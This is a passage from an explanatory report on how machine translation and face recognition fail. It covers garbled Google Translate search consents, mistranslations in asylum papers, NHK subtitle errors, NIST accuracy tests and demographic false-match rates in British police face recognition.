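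The government argued that the trooper had reasonably relied on Google Translate. The Kansas judge thought this might be reasonable for asking a driver's name or destination, but not for obtaining consent to a search, especially when more reliable options were available. A year earlier, a federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result in a case with almost the same Spanish phrase. *Grosdidier on Using Google Translate to Obtain Search Consents* describes how a trooper there twice asked a driver called Salas Antuna "¿Puedo buscar?" while pointing to his eyes, and the driver said yes both times. Both troopers used gestures, but the Kansas judge distinguished the cases by what the drivers did. Salas Antuna had already opened his trunk when the trooper asked in English, which suggested that he understood.

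As in the Kansas case, a Pennsylvania court excluded evidence, according to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by an interpreter. In December 2018, a state trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. One of the driver's answers came out as "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase", followed by more garbled text. The app had to recognise his speech before translating it, so some of the errors may have come from speech recognition. The trooper had Spanish consent forms in his car but didn't use them. A state appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2021.

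In French legal documents, "Madame X, épouse Y" means "Mrs X, wife of Y", but *épouse* can also mean "marries". The legal translator Ariella Baltié checked an AI translation that had turned the phrase into a statement that Mrs X marries Y. The comma makes that reading unlikely, and anyone used to French legal documents would recognise the formula. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish article, relays this anecdote from the BBC. Taralej's *Ерата на AI*, a Bulgarian account of the same BBC piece, adds that a client had translated the papers with AI before asking Baltié to check them. She caught the error, so there is no known harm.

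### Missing legal or social context

Baltié found another error in the same papers, where "le demandeur", the person who brings a lawsuit, had been translated as "the requester". That could be right elsewhere, but in a court document the word should be "claimant" or "plaintiff". The rest of the document would make the right choice clear, if the system receives it.

Sometimes the necessary information is not in the document at all. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used Google's translation software to subtitle live streams of its English-language international channel. On February 10, 2025, during a report on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit, an employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles contained "Diaoyu Islands", China's name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025)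 gives one of the subtitles as "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", which combines China's name with Japan's claim. Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) explains that the software translated from English subtitles generated from the broadcast's audio.

Diaoyu is the usual name in Chinese, so a system with no information about the speaker is most likely to use it. NHK couldn't accept it because the choice of name implies a position in the dispute. A glossary with a fixed translation for the islands might have prevented this error. But NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said unstable translations had become a wider problem, and NHK ended the service in all nine languages the day the error was discovered. He wants NHK to develop its own translation system.

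Pronouns cause a similar problem in asylum cases. Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, uses one word for "he" and "she", and so does Haitian Creole. If a woman describes an attack by her husband, a system that translates one sentence at a time can easily confuse who did what. TRT World's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* lists mixed-up pronouns, wrong time frames and names translated as months among the common errors, but gives no original wording for any of them. The Spanish name Julio, which also means July, could cause the last error.

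The article's most detailed case is "Carlos", a Brazilian who fled gang activity and spent six months in immigration detention in California. He cannot read or write, so he dictated his asylum papers into a tablet with a translation app. According to Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, the form that reached the court gave the wrong city and state and contained reversed sentences. Zuza believes these errors are why his first attempts to get released were rejected. She may be right, but her opinion doesn't establish the cause.

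Zuza works with Respond Crisis Translation, a group that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. One of its translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his Afghan cases. The share among all Afghan asylum cases may be lower, because people whose papers contain bad translations are probably more likely to need the group's help. Google told the journalists that it tests each language it supports to ensure high quality.

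### Why most mistranslations go unreported

People use machine translation mostly because they can't read the source text, so they usually can't notice a mistake in the translation. The Kansas trooper testified that he had no way to check the Spanish and judged the translation by whether the driver's answers seemed appropriate. The government's lawyers pointed out that he couldn't have checked a human interpreter's Spanish either, but an interpreter can notice that a driver is confused, rephrase the question, and later testify about what was said.

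Fluent output makes errors harder to notice. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator quoted by Realtid, found an AI translation in which the Greek letter μ, for "micro", had become "milli". A dose of 50 micrograms would become 50 milligrams, a thousand times too much, in a sentence that still reads well. The letter is unambiguous in a dosage and common in medical texts, so this error doesn't fit any of the three kinds of unusual input well. The file may have caused it, since the old Symbol font stores μ as the letter m, but that is a guess. Bereuter thinks the problem has worsened as translations have come to sound more natural. Her anecdote can't show how often such errors happen, which requires studies that check many translations.

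Readers may not know they are reading a machine translation. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a British asylum appeal in which a witness submitted an English letter and said that his daughter had translated it. The lawyers who filed the letter missed a stray offer at the end to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", but the judge noticed it. The witness then explained that ChatGPT had translated his Arabic and that his daughter had compared the two versions. The case involved no known mistranslation, but the use of ChatGPT came to light only because of the leftover text.

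Mistakes therefore tend to come to light when somebody who knows both languages happens to look. Yahoo News Japan's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025) reports that after an NHK employee spotted the wrong island name, the broadcaster searched the previous week's subtitles and found similar errors it had missed. Wikipedia has many bilingual editors, and they restricted several paid translators after finding that AI translations had added errors to articles. OSnews' *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* quotes 404 Media's original report, which calls these errors hallucinations. An asylum seeker who can't read English is much less likely to find a mistake in their own application.

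The known cases are also a biased sample. An obscene name for a president looks wrong even to someone who knows no Burmese, but a wrong date in an asylum form does not. The traffic stops became public because the troopers found something illegal, which gave defense lawyers a reason to examine the translation. If a trooper searches a car after the same bad question and finds nothing, there is no court opinion. Errors that hide a threat, such as the Burmese rainbow, are even less likely to surface, because nobody has a reason to question a sentence that looks harmless.

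### Systems that have since changed

The older cases are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. All the Google errors above predate the company's gradual switch to Gemini, which began ten months after NHK ended its subtitles. A Gemini model may well translate "Can I search the car?" correctly, but someone would still have to specify which name NHK uses for the islands.

It is less clear which technology made Facebook's errors. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* reports that the company announced its switch to neural translation in August 2017, two months before the arrest. The error therefore can't simply be blamed on the older statistical technology, though the announcement doesn't show which model translated the caption. Facebook restored its Burmese feature after the 2018 removal and repaired it again after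 Xi's visit. The "épouse" and "micro" errors reached the press in October 2026, so they probably involve newer systems, but neither account names the software.

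## Laboratory tests of face recognition on difficult photographs

Laboratory tests can measure how often face recognition fails, which case reports can't. Testers run up to millions of searches using photographs of people whose identities they already know, and check whether each result is correct. This gives an error rate for one algorithm on one set of photographs. How well that rate applies to a police search depends on how closely the police photograph resembles those in the test.

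### How NIST tests an algorithm

Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evaluation. Developers can test their own algorithm on public photographs. An outside body can test it on photographs the developers have never seen. Someone can also test the whole system, including the camera, in a real setting such as a boarding gate.

NIST runs developers' face recognition programs itself, on photographs it keeps secret so that developers can't tune their programs to them. Developers submit compiled programs that fit an interface NIST has specified, so NIST can run the algorithms without learning how they work. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Ongoing* allows a new submission every four months. Many submissions are prototypes, and a system that a police force bought years ago may perform much worse.

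*Face Recognition*, a talk by the NIST scientist Grother (2026), shows how much the age of an algorithm can matter. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. For two algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score as high as these two pictures. For one algorithm from 2014 the figure was one in 500, and for another it was almost half.

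### Results on standard portraits

In its main gallery test, NIST sets the false positive identification rate at 0.3% and compares how many people each algorithm misses. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that by February 2023, the best algorithm correctly matched 99.88% of faces in the test with 12 million mugshots and missed 0.12%. The best algorithm in NIST's 2018 comparison missed 7.9%, but part of that gap comes from NIST's stricter false positive limit of 0.1% in that comparison.

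Many of the remaining misses occur because the right person's score falls below the threshold. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's page, reports that the company's own algorithm missed 0.65% of people in the 12-million test with a threshold. Without a threshold, it failed to rank the right person first in 0.13% of searches. So in about four out of five misses, the right person ranked first but scored too low.

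The best miss rate for border photographs searched against visa portraits is 0.13%. Kim and colleagues put the gallery for this test at 12.4 million people, but Neurotechnology's list of NIST's tests gives 1.6 million. The larger number may be the gallery size for the mugshot test. If so, the border result is less impressive than it looks, because a smaller gallery contains fewer lookalikes.

NIST also searches the visa gallery with photographs from kiosks. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST* reports that in February 2024 the Japanese company NEC led on kiosk photographs, while the Chinese company CloudWalk led on border photographs and full profiles. A buyer therefore needs the result for the kind of photograph they will use. The rankings also keep changing. A year before NEC's result, CloudWalk had led on kiosk photographs too, and IDEMIA Public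 Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in a newer round.

### Tattoos and T-shirts in the test set

At such low error rates, mistakes in the test set can noticeably affect the results. Twelve unusable photographs in every 10,000 would be enough to produce a miss rate of 0.12%. NIST (2021) found that some of its supposed portraits were profile views, tattoos of faces, faces printed on T-shirts, or photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. After NIST corrected for these images, the measured miss rate fell for every algorithm.

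The correction also changed a comparison between two kinds of gallery, one that stores only a recent photograph of each person and one that combines all the photographs of a person taken over the years. The miss rate fell more for the gallery of recent photographs, which now gave better results than the full collection. This is probably because a single stored picture of a tattoo gives the algorithm no face to match, while a larger collection usually contains a real portrait as well.

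These images were mistakes in different senses. An algorithm shouldn't be penalised for failing to recognise somebody from his T-shirt. But a profile view does show the right person, and police sometimes have nothing better. Removing profile views makes the test a cleaner measure of performance on frontal portraits, but it also makes the results less useful for judging how an algorithm would do in difficult searches.

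Errors in the test set can also inflate the false positive rate. Grother found that some pairs of supposedly different people in the 12-million mugshot gallery scored as high as true matches. Some were twins or other siblings, but others were one person enrolled under two identities. If the software matches a man to his second identity, the test counts that correct match as a false positive.

### Turned heads and old photographs

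Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable conditions. For a standard portrait, the head should be turned or tilted up or down no more than five degrees and leaned sideways no more than eight. Modern algorithms can handle much more than that. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with other pictures of himself. In his 2023 trial, algorithms ranked him first with a high score when his head was turned 60 degrees and when he wore sunglasses. By 2026 they could do the same with a full profile taken ten years after the portrait. A few pictures still failed, including one for which he did not appear among the first 50 candidates. This demonstration can't provide an error rate because it used photographs of only one man.

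Public test sets allow a rough comparison between kinds of difficulty. Kim and colleagues list one small network's results on five sets of paired photographs. The network, which was trained on about half a million photographs, has to decide whether each pair shows the same person.

| Test set | Main difficulty | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | Good-quality web photographs | 99.38% |
| CFP-FP | Frontal face against profile | 96.91% |
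| AgeDB | Age difference | 94.50% |
| CALFW | LFW people, larger age difference | 93.35% |
| CPLFW | LFW people, different head positions | 89.78% |

The error rate is about sixteen times as high on the last set as on the first. Better networks have narrowed the gap, and the best one in the survey is 99.32% accurate at matching frontal faces with profiles. That is still about one error in 150 pairs, which would be far too many in a search that makes a million comparisons.

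A turned head can cause misses, because a side view has less in common with the stored portrait. Grother shows that false matches between strangers also become more common as the head turns, possibly because the embedding partly records the angle, so that two strangers in profile have similar embeddings. Whatever the cause, a threshold that is strict enough for frontal portraits may be too loose for side views. NIST's verification test now has a separate category for border photographs with the head turned by 45 degrees or more, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

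NIST tests the effect of ageing with pairs of photographs taken years apart. The gap is at least ten years for border photographs in one gallery test and at least twelve years for mugshots in another. Grother's conditions for a successful search include a stored photograph no more than "X years old", but he doesn't specify X. There is probably no single value, because people age differently and algorithms keep improving.

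### Injured faces

In 2019 NIST attributed most of the remaining errors on good portraits to long-term ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. Grother's list for 2026 includes the same three causes and adds children, whose faces change quickly as they grow. Progress since 2019 has therefore made these failures rarer but has not eliminated them.

This evidence about injury comes from failed searches. It shows that injured faces are common among the failures, but not how often the algorithms fail on injured faces. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 searches fail and that ten of those involve an injury. If the test contains 50 injured faces, the algorithm fails on 20% of them. If it contains 1,000, the algorithm fails on 1%. To find the actual rate, testers would have to count the injured faces that the algorithm recognised correctly.

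### Masks and twins

A mask hides the nose and mouth, and sunglasses hide the eyes. The network then has to rely on the rest of the face, which may be similar in two people whose whole faces are easy to tell apart. Grother cites Apple's claim that a random stranger has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID. Apple warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and that a mask raises it further. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, and they don't include a rate for any of these groups.

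NIST now has a separate test for telling twins apart. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, according to Grother. Fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings, and many pairs are of different sexes, so identical twins are the main problem.

Identical twins limit how well face recognition can work with a large gallery. Suppose the gallery contains half the population and the software accepts every identical twin as a match. An identical twin outside the gallery has about an even chance of having their twin in it. About 0.35% of searches for people outside the gallery would then return a twin, which is more than the 0.3% NIST allows for all false positives. Raising the threshold enough to exclude twins would also exclude many ordinary photographs of the right person.

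### Demographic groups

In a December 2019 study, NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs of more than eight million people. The accuracy of most algorithms varied widely between demographic groups.

For gallery searches, NIST chose a threshold at which searches for white men who weren't in the gallery returned a match at a given rate, such as 0.3%. It then applied that threshold to everyone else, just as the operator of a real system normally uses one threshold for all. NIST points out that its choice of white men as the baseline was arbitrary. The choice affects the absolute rates, but it can't create a difference between two groups that the algorithm treats alike.

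Some differences could come from the camera's height. If nobody adjusts it, the camera photographs short people from above and tall people from below, and the angle affects most algorithms. NIST expected little of this effect in its mugshots, because the camera stands about two metres away and police usually tell people to look at it.

Newer algorithms still show large differences between groups. Grother presented results for one of them, from the company Innovatrics, on men aged 20 to 35. Its threshold was supposed to produce a false match in about one in 33,000 comparisons between strangers. The actual rate was about one in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, one in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam, and one in 1,550 for two born in Ghana, which is about fifteen times the Polish rate. Other algorithms may do better or worse. NIST now publishes differences in false matches and misses by sex and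 region of birth alongside its other results.

Comparisons between a Polish man and a Ghanaian man produced a false match about once in a million comparisons, or less often. A test that pairs strangers from all over the world contains many such easy comparisons, so its average false match rate can be much lower than the rate within one group. The rate within a group matters more in practice, because a gallery in Ghana, for example, would contain mostly Ghanaians. Higher rates within groups also mean that a wrong candidate will usually share the suspect's sex and ethnicity, which makes the error less obvious to a person checking it.

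### Blur and low resolution

Faces in surveillance footage may be only a few dozen pixels wide, and the details that distinguish two people may be missing. Low resolution, like a turned head, can produce false matches as well as misses. Grother gives an example in which a face of 32 by 24 pixels scored high against a picture of another person, and warns operators to keep such images out of the system.

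In academic tests, face recognition is less accurate on difficult photographs than on portraits. The TinyFace test set contains faces cropped from crowd scenes, with an average size of 20 by 16 pixels. The best network in *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) ranked the right person first in 76.18% of TinyFace searches. Every person searched for was in the gallery. The best earlier network in the paper's comparison reached 75.80%, so progress on this set has become slow.

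They also tested their network on IJB-S, a set of surveillance videos of 202 people, using surveillance footage as both the probe and the gallery. The network's top match was the right person 44.81% of the time. When they set a threshold so that only 1% of searches for absent people returned a match, the network correctly identified 14.85% of the people who were present. Commercial algorithms may do better, but this network searched among only about 200 people, not 12 million.

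Training on poor images helps only if developers do it carefully. According to Narayan and Patel, networks rely on skin texture and fine details in sharp photographs, but on the broad shape of the face in poor ones. When they trained a standard network further on surveillance-style footage, it performed worse, even on that kind of footage, because the new training had overwritten some of what the network had learned from sharp photographs. Their own network has three smaller parts, two of which process each patch of the image. Some parts can therefore adapt to poor images while others keep what they learned before, which accounts for part of the improvement.

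Narayan and Patel cite research suggesting that enlarging the image with software instead can invent facial details. These details are plausible but may belong to nobody or to the wrong person. The result looks like a better photograph, much as a hallucinated translation can look like a good one.

### The effect of adding people to the gallery

Kim and colleagues report another experiment on IJB-S, in which the gallery initially held good photographs of the same 202 people and the probes were surveillance videos taken from various heights and distances. The correct person ranked first in 62.0% of searches. After 10,000 people from another dataset were added to the gallery, that figure fell to 48.4%. The videos were the same, so about one search in seven went wrong only because one of the added people now outscored the correct person.

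A lookalike can more easily outscore the right person when the image is poor, because the right person's own score is low. A sharp portrait may leave a large gap between the right person's score and the best lookalike's, even among millions of faces, but a blurred video leaves a small gap or none.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* cites a study by Vareto and colleagues in which first-place accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the gallery grew by a given factor, for galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people. If that pattern holds here, accuracy falls by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase, and a gallery of one million would reduce it to about 32%. That figure is only a rough guess, because it is a long extrapolation from two numbers. The added people may also have been too easy to reject, because their photographs came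 from another source and may have looked different in ways unrelated to the faces. In that case, a real gallery of the same size would reduce accuracy more.

### Detecting that the person is not in the gallery

Even in experiments with a growing gallery, the right person is always somewhere in it. In a criminal investigation the person is often missing from the gallery, so it would be useful if the software could return no name. A threshold on the match score does this to some extent, but it also makes the software miss more people who are in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes looking at the other stored photographs of the top candidate.

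Suppose the top candidate is a man with four photographs in the gallery. If he is the person in the probe image, his other three photographs should also rank near the top, say second, third and sixth. If he is someone else, one of his photographs may have come first because of a similar beard, expression or shadow. His other photographs may not share that feature, so they might rank 90th, 400th and 2,000th. A small neural network uses the three ranks to decide whether the person in the probe image is in the gallery.

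To train and test it, the researchers searched with each probe image twice, once with four photographs of the right person in the gallery and once with none. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. They repeated the experiment with probe images that were blurred, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, or distorted by simulated air turbulence, and with real photographs of people in sunglasses. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions for white men in one of the two datasets, for each of the four networks used to compute the embeddings.

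| Network | Unaltered | Blur | Low resolution | Sunglasses | Turbulence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FaceNet | 93.81 | 71.90 | 50.00 | 74.76 | 82.86 |
| ArcFace | 95.71 | 83.67 | 71.90 | 83.33 | 85.24 |
| AdaFace | 96.67 | 94.29 | 90.04 | 94.76 | 96.02 |
| TransFace | 97.62 | 95.22 | 91.63 | 96.19 | 96.42 |

With FaceNet, the oldest of the four networks, the method does no better than a coin toss at low resolution. With the two newest, it stays above 90%. Each percentage comes from only about 200 searches, so a difference of one or two points means little, but the gap between the old and new networks is much too large to be due to chance.

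The researchers also compared their method with an ordinary threshold, this time on unaltered photographs of Black men from the other dataset. Their method made the right decision in 97.74% of searches, and the threshold in 71.35%. The comparison unfairly favors the new method because the two were not held to the same false positive rate. The researchers set the threshold to allow only one false positive in 10,000 searches, so nearly all of its errors should be misses. Half of the people searched for were present, so an accuracy of 71.35% implies that the threshold missed about 57% of them. The new method had no such limit on false positives. If its errors were evenly divided between misses and false positives, it gave a false positive in about 2.3% of searches for absent people, more than 200 times the rate set for the threshold.

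A method with an error rate of 2.3% can still be useful to an investigator. If four in ten of the people searched for are in the gallery, about 3% of the candidates the method accepts are wrong, compared with at least 60% of the top candidates on an unfiltered list. But if only one in twenty is in the gallery, about 30% of the accepted candidates are wrong.

The method lets a system decline to answer only if it has at least one more photograph of the top candidate, and the published results use three more. The researchers trained a separate decision network for each demographic group and each kind of image damage, so an operator would have to know which one to use. They did not test images that are blurred, dark and partly covered at the same time, as real surveillance images can be. The method would also probably fail on identical twins. If the wrong twin comes first, that twin's other photographs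 will rank highly too, because the resemblance isn't limited to one picture.

A system can also reject a bad photograph before searching. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* describes a 2023 test of software that looks for specific defects in an image. The test included seven submissions and 20 quality measures. Such a check could keep a tiny face, or one turned too far from the camera, from reaching the search. It can't detect that the person is missing from the gallery, because even a perfect photograph may show someone who was never enrolled.

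### What tests on cooperative portraits leave out

People sitting for a mugshot or visa photograph usually face the camera in reasonable light, unlike people walking past a shop camera. NIST also tests harder material, including video of people who are not cooperating, but the accuracy figures that vendors advertise mostly come from portraits. In 2019, NIST estimated that even in its own tests, the scores of true matches could not be distinguished from those of false matches for at least 5% of images, so a person would have to decide.

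A small share of poor photographs can account for nearly all the errors. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the gallery. In 900 of them they have a good portrait, and the software misses 0.12%, or about one person. In the other 100 they have a poor surveillance image, and the software misses half. The total is about 51 misses, whereas applying the portrait benchmark's error rate to all 1,000 searches would give about one.

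First-place accuracy doesn't measure false positives, because it only counts searches for people who are in the gallery. Laboratory tests of algorithms also start with a photograph that has already been chosen. In Dillon's case that was a picture of a screen, and no test of the algorithm would have measured the effect of using it. The tests also don't include the investigator who receives the candidate list. Grother stresses that NIST's results are not a certification. A police force that buys the top-ranked algorithm still has to find out how it performs with the force's own cameras, gallery and staff.

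## Tests of face recognition in police use

Police mainly use face recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture from an investigation, and software compares it with stored custody photographs. In live recognition, a camera, usually on a marked van, scans everyone who walks past, and the system alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has tested both uses with volunteers, so it knew which faces should match. Police forces also publish statistics from real use, but there nobody knows the correct result for most of the faces.

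### The Police National Database test

British police run about 25,000 face recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the software, made by Cognitec. The results appeared in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* in December 2025. The tested version dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated the product several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

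The 401 volunteers were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. Photographers took mugshot-style portraits of them and other pictures with a phone and an ordinary camera. The volunteers also supplied selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It also included a portrait of the person in the probe image for 3,513 searches, but not for another 3,914.

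These photographs were of good quality, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, and photographers retook blurred phone pictures. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The images police search with are often worse. *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, a UA.News article citing the Guardian, reports that inspectors found police submitting blurred photographs and frames with several faces.

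The table shows the laboratory's results with a threshold applied. The second column gives the percentage of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the gallery. The other columns give the false positive identification rate, also in percent.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, everyone | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
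| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 71.6 | 26.8 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was much higher for women (9.9%) than for men (0.4%). Among Asian subjects, it was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), although that difference could be due to chance.

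### Why one threshold affects groups differently

In most searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, the highest-scoring stranger scored above 0.70. For white women this happened in about one search in seven. The software evidently places the faces of Black women closer together than those of white women, though the test doesn't establish why. NIST similarly found higher false match rates within some groups than others.

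At a threshold of 0.90, no stranger scored high enough to match, so no group had false positives and the difference disappeared. As the threshold fell, Black women were the first to get false positives. Their false positive rate was about 100 times that of white women at 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and 5 times at 0.70. The ratio shrank because white women began to get false positives too, but the gap in percentage points kept growing. Someone who wanted to make the software look bad could quote either the ratio at 0.80 or the gap at 0.70.

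The ratio of 100 is also imprecise. The standard error for white subjects is as large as their rate, which suggests that a single volunteer produced all their false positives. For the 60 Black women, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so their true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%, which is still far above the rate for white subjects.

A strict threshold also affects groups unequally. At 0.90, the software failed to return 13% of Black subjects who were in the gallery (17% of Black men), 9% of white subjects and 2% of Asian subjects. A miss is a bigger problem for the victim of the crime than for the person in the probe image.

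A false match mainly harms the person in the gallery who becomes a suspect. To estimate who these people would be, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top false candidates but only about 1% of arrests, while white men made up 29% of the candidates and 69% of arrests. White men still outnumbered Black women among the false candidates because police search for white men so much more often.

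These percentages don't carry over directly to the real database, which is about 100 times as large as the test gallery and isn't balanced. If its demographics resemble those of arrests, it holds roughly 190,000 images of Black women, about six times as many as the test gallery, and 13 million images of white men, more than 400 times as many. The extra images of white men give the software many more chances to find a lookalike for a white suspect. At a given threshold, false positives are therefore probably more common for every group in real searches than in the test, and the gap between groups may be narrower.

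### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change.

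Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Wilding and Boffey put the reversal in the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate, says the council told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting again later that month. Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator was told only in late 2025, which its deputy commissioner called disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

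Whether the fall from 56% to 14% was a great loss of leads depends on how many of the lost results were right. Suppose that the new threshold was 0.90 and that police photographs were as good as the laboratory's. The software would then find about 92% of the people who are in the database and return almost nobody else, so 14 results per 100 searches would mean that about 15 of the 100 people were in it. The old setting would have returned nearly all of those 15, along with 41 strangers. On these assumptions, police lost about one correct lead per 100 searches and got rid of 41 false ones.

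Poor photographs can greatly change the calculation because they lower the right person's score, often to between the two thresholds. Many of the results lost at the higher threshold may then have been correct. The inspectorate says the higher setting reduced both false positives and successful matches. To find out which fell more, someone would have to follow up a sample of the searches that returned no results. Forces could not clearly show the inspectors that face recognition had improved their performance.

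Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. That rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's table.

The Home Office acknowledges that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups, but only "in a limited set of circumstances". That understates a rate of one in ten for Black women, if the setting is 0.80. The department's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match, and that police must find other evidence before they act. It says police have reissued the guidance on this. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't measure how many errors officers catch.

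According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. Alvi Choudhury's arrest is one reason to treat that with caution. The inspectorate later looked into whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests but could not establish this with certainty. Poor records make it hard to find out. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that 22 of them sent in an incomplete return or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

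### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the laboratory has tested it too. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the new algorithm is highly accurate at settings where it shows no significant difference between demographic groups. The benefit therefore depends on police choosing one of those settings and keeping it when forces ask for more leads.

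The Home Office had expected the new algorithm to become operational in 2026, but it was not in service by November. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government now plans to make it available to police in 2027. The inspectorate recommends a national face recognition system by December 2027. Police still search with the Cognitec software, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch points out.

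### Live cameras in London and Cardiff

The National Physical Laboratory has tested NEC's live face recognition software for the Metropolitan Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023) and has also tested Corsight's. Both tests used the same video of 401 volunteers. According to the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the volunteers joined the crowds passing police cameras in Oxford Street, Piccadilly Circus and Cardiff on five days in the summer of 2022. Each walked past about ten times, for a total of nearly 4,000 walks. The laboratory then ran the recordings through the software against a watchlist of about 180,000 custody images, once with the volunteers' portraits added and once without.

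Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that NEC's system gave more false positives and showed some demographic differences at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, but showed no statistically significant demographic differences at 0.60 or above. Corsight's thresholds are on a different scale. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in practice, its system recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks and gave seven false alerts. From this the laboratory estimated one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800.

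The two scales are easy to confuse. Essex Police, which uses Corsight, once said it would set its threshold at "0.6 or above" to treat groups fairly. Big Brother Watch noticed that the figure came from the test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

The laboratory considers Corsight equitable at 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three people had false alerts, which the laboratory says is too few to reveal a difference. The published averages imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven alerts, on half of her ten walks. A Black man and an Asian man set off one each. A false alert therefore seems to depend much more on who is walking past than on chance during one walk, so 4,000 walks by 401 people are weaker evidence than walks by 4,000 different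 people would be.

This also affects what "one in 57,000" means. The woman presumably resembled somebody on the watchlist. A watchlist a hundredth of the size would probably leave that person out, and the cameras would then stop flagging her. If it included that person, they would still flag her about half the times she passed. The smaller list would cut the average risk a hundredfold, but the few people who resemble someone still on it would face nearly the same risk as before.

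With a lower threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people, and the differences became significant. Black women had a false positive rate of 2.67% with the full watchlist, which the laboratory scaled to 0.267% for a list of 18,000 and 0.027% for a list of 1,800. The limit suggested in British police guidance is one in 1,000, or 0.1%, so the laboratory calls the threshold of 50 inequitable with the list of 18,000 and equitable with the list of 1,800. The ratio between the groups is the same for both lists, but the laboratory ignores a difference when even the worst-affected group has few false alerts.

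### Choosing the denominator

Police in Western Australia tested live cameras from June to October 2026 with NEC's software and a watchlist of about 4,000 people. After three months, the system had scanned 905,117 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The police put the error rate at 0.0009%, which is correct if one divides by faces scanned:

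8 / 905,117 ≈ 0.0009%

8 / 209 ≈ 3.8%

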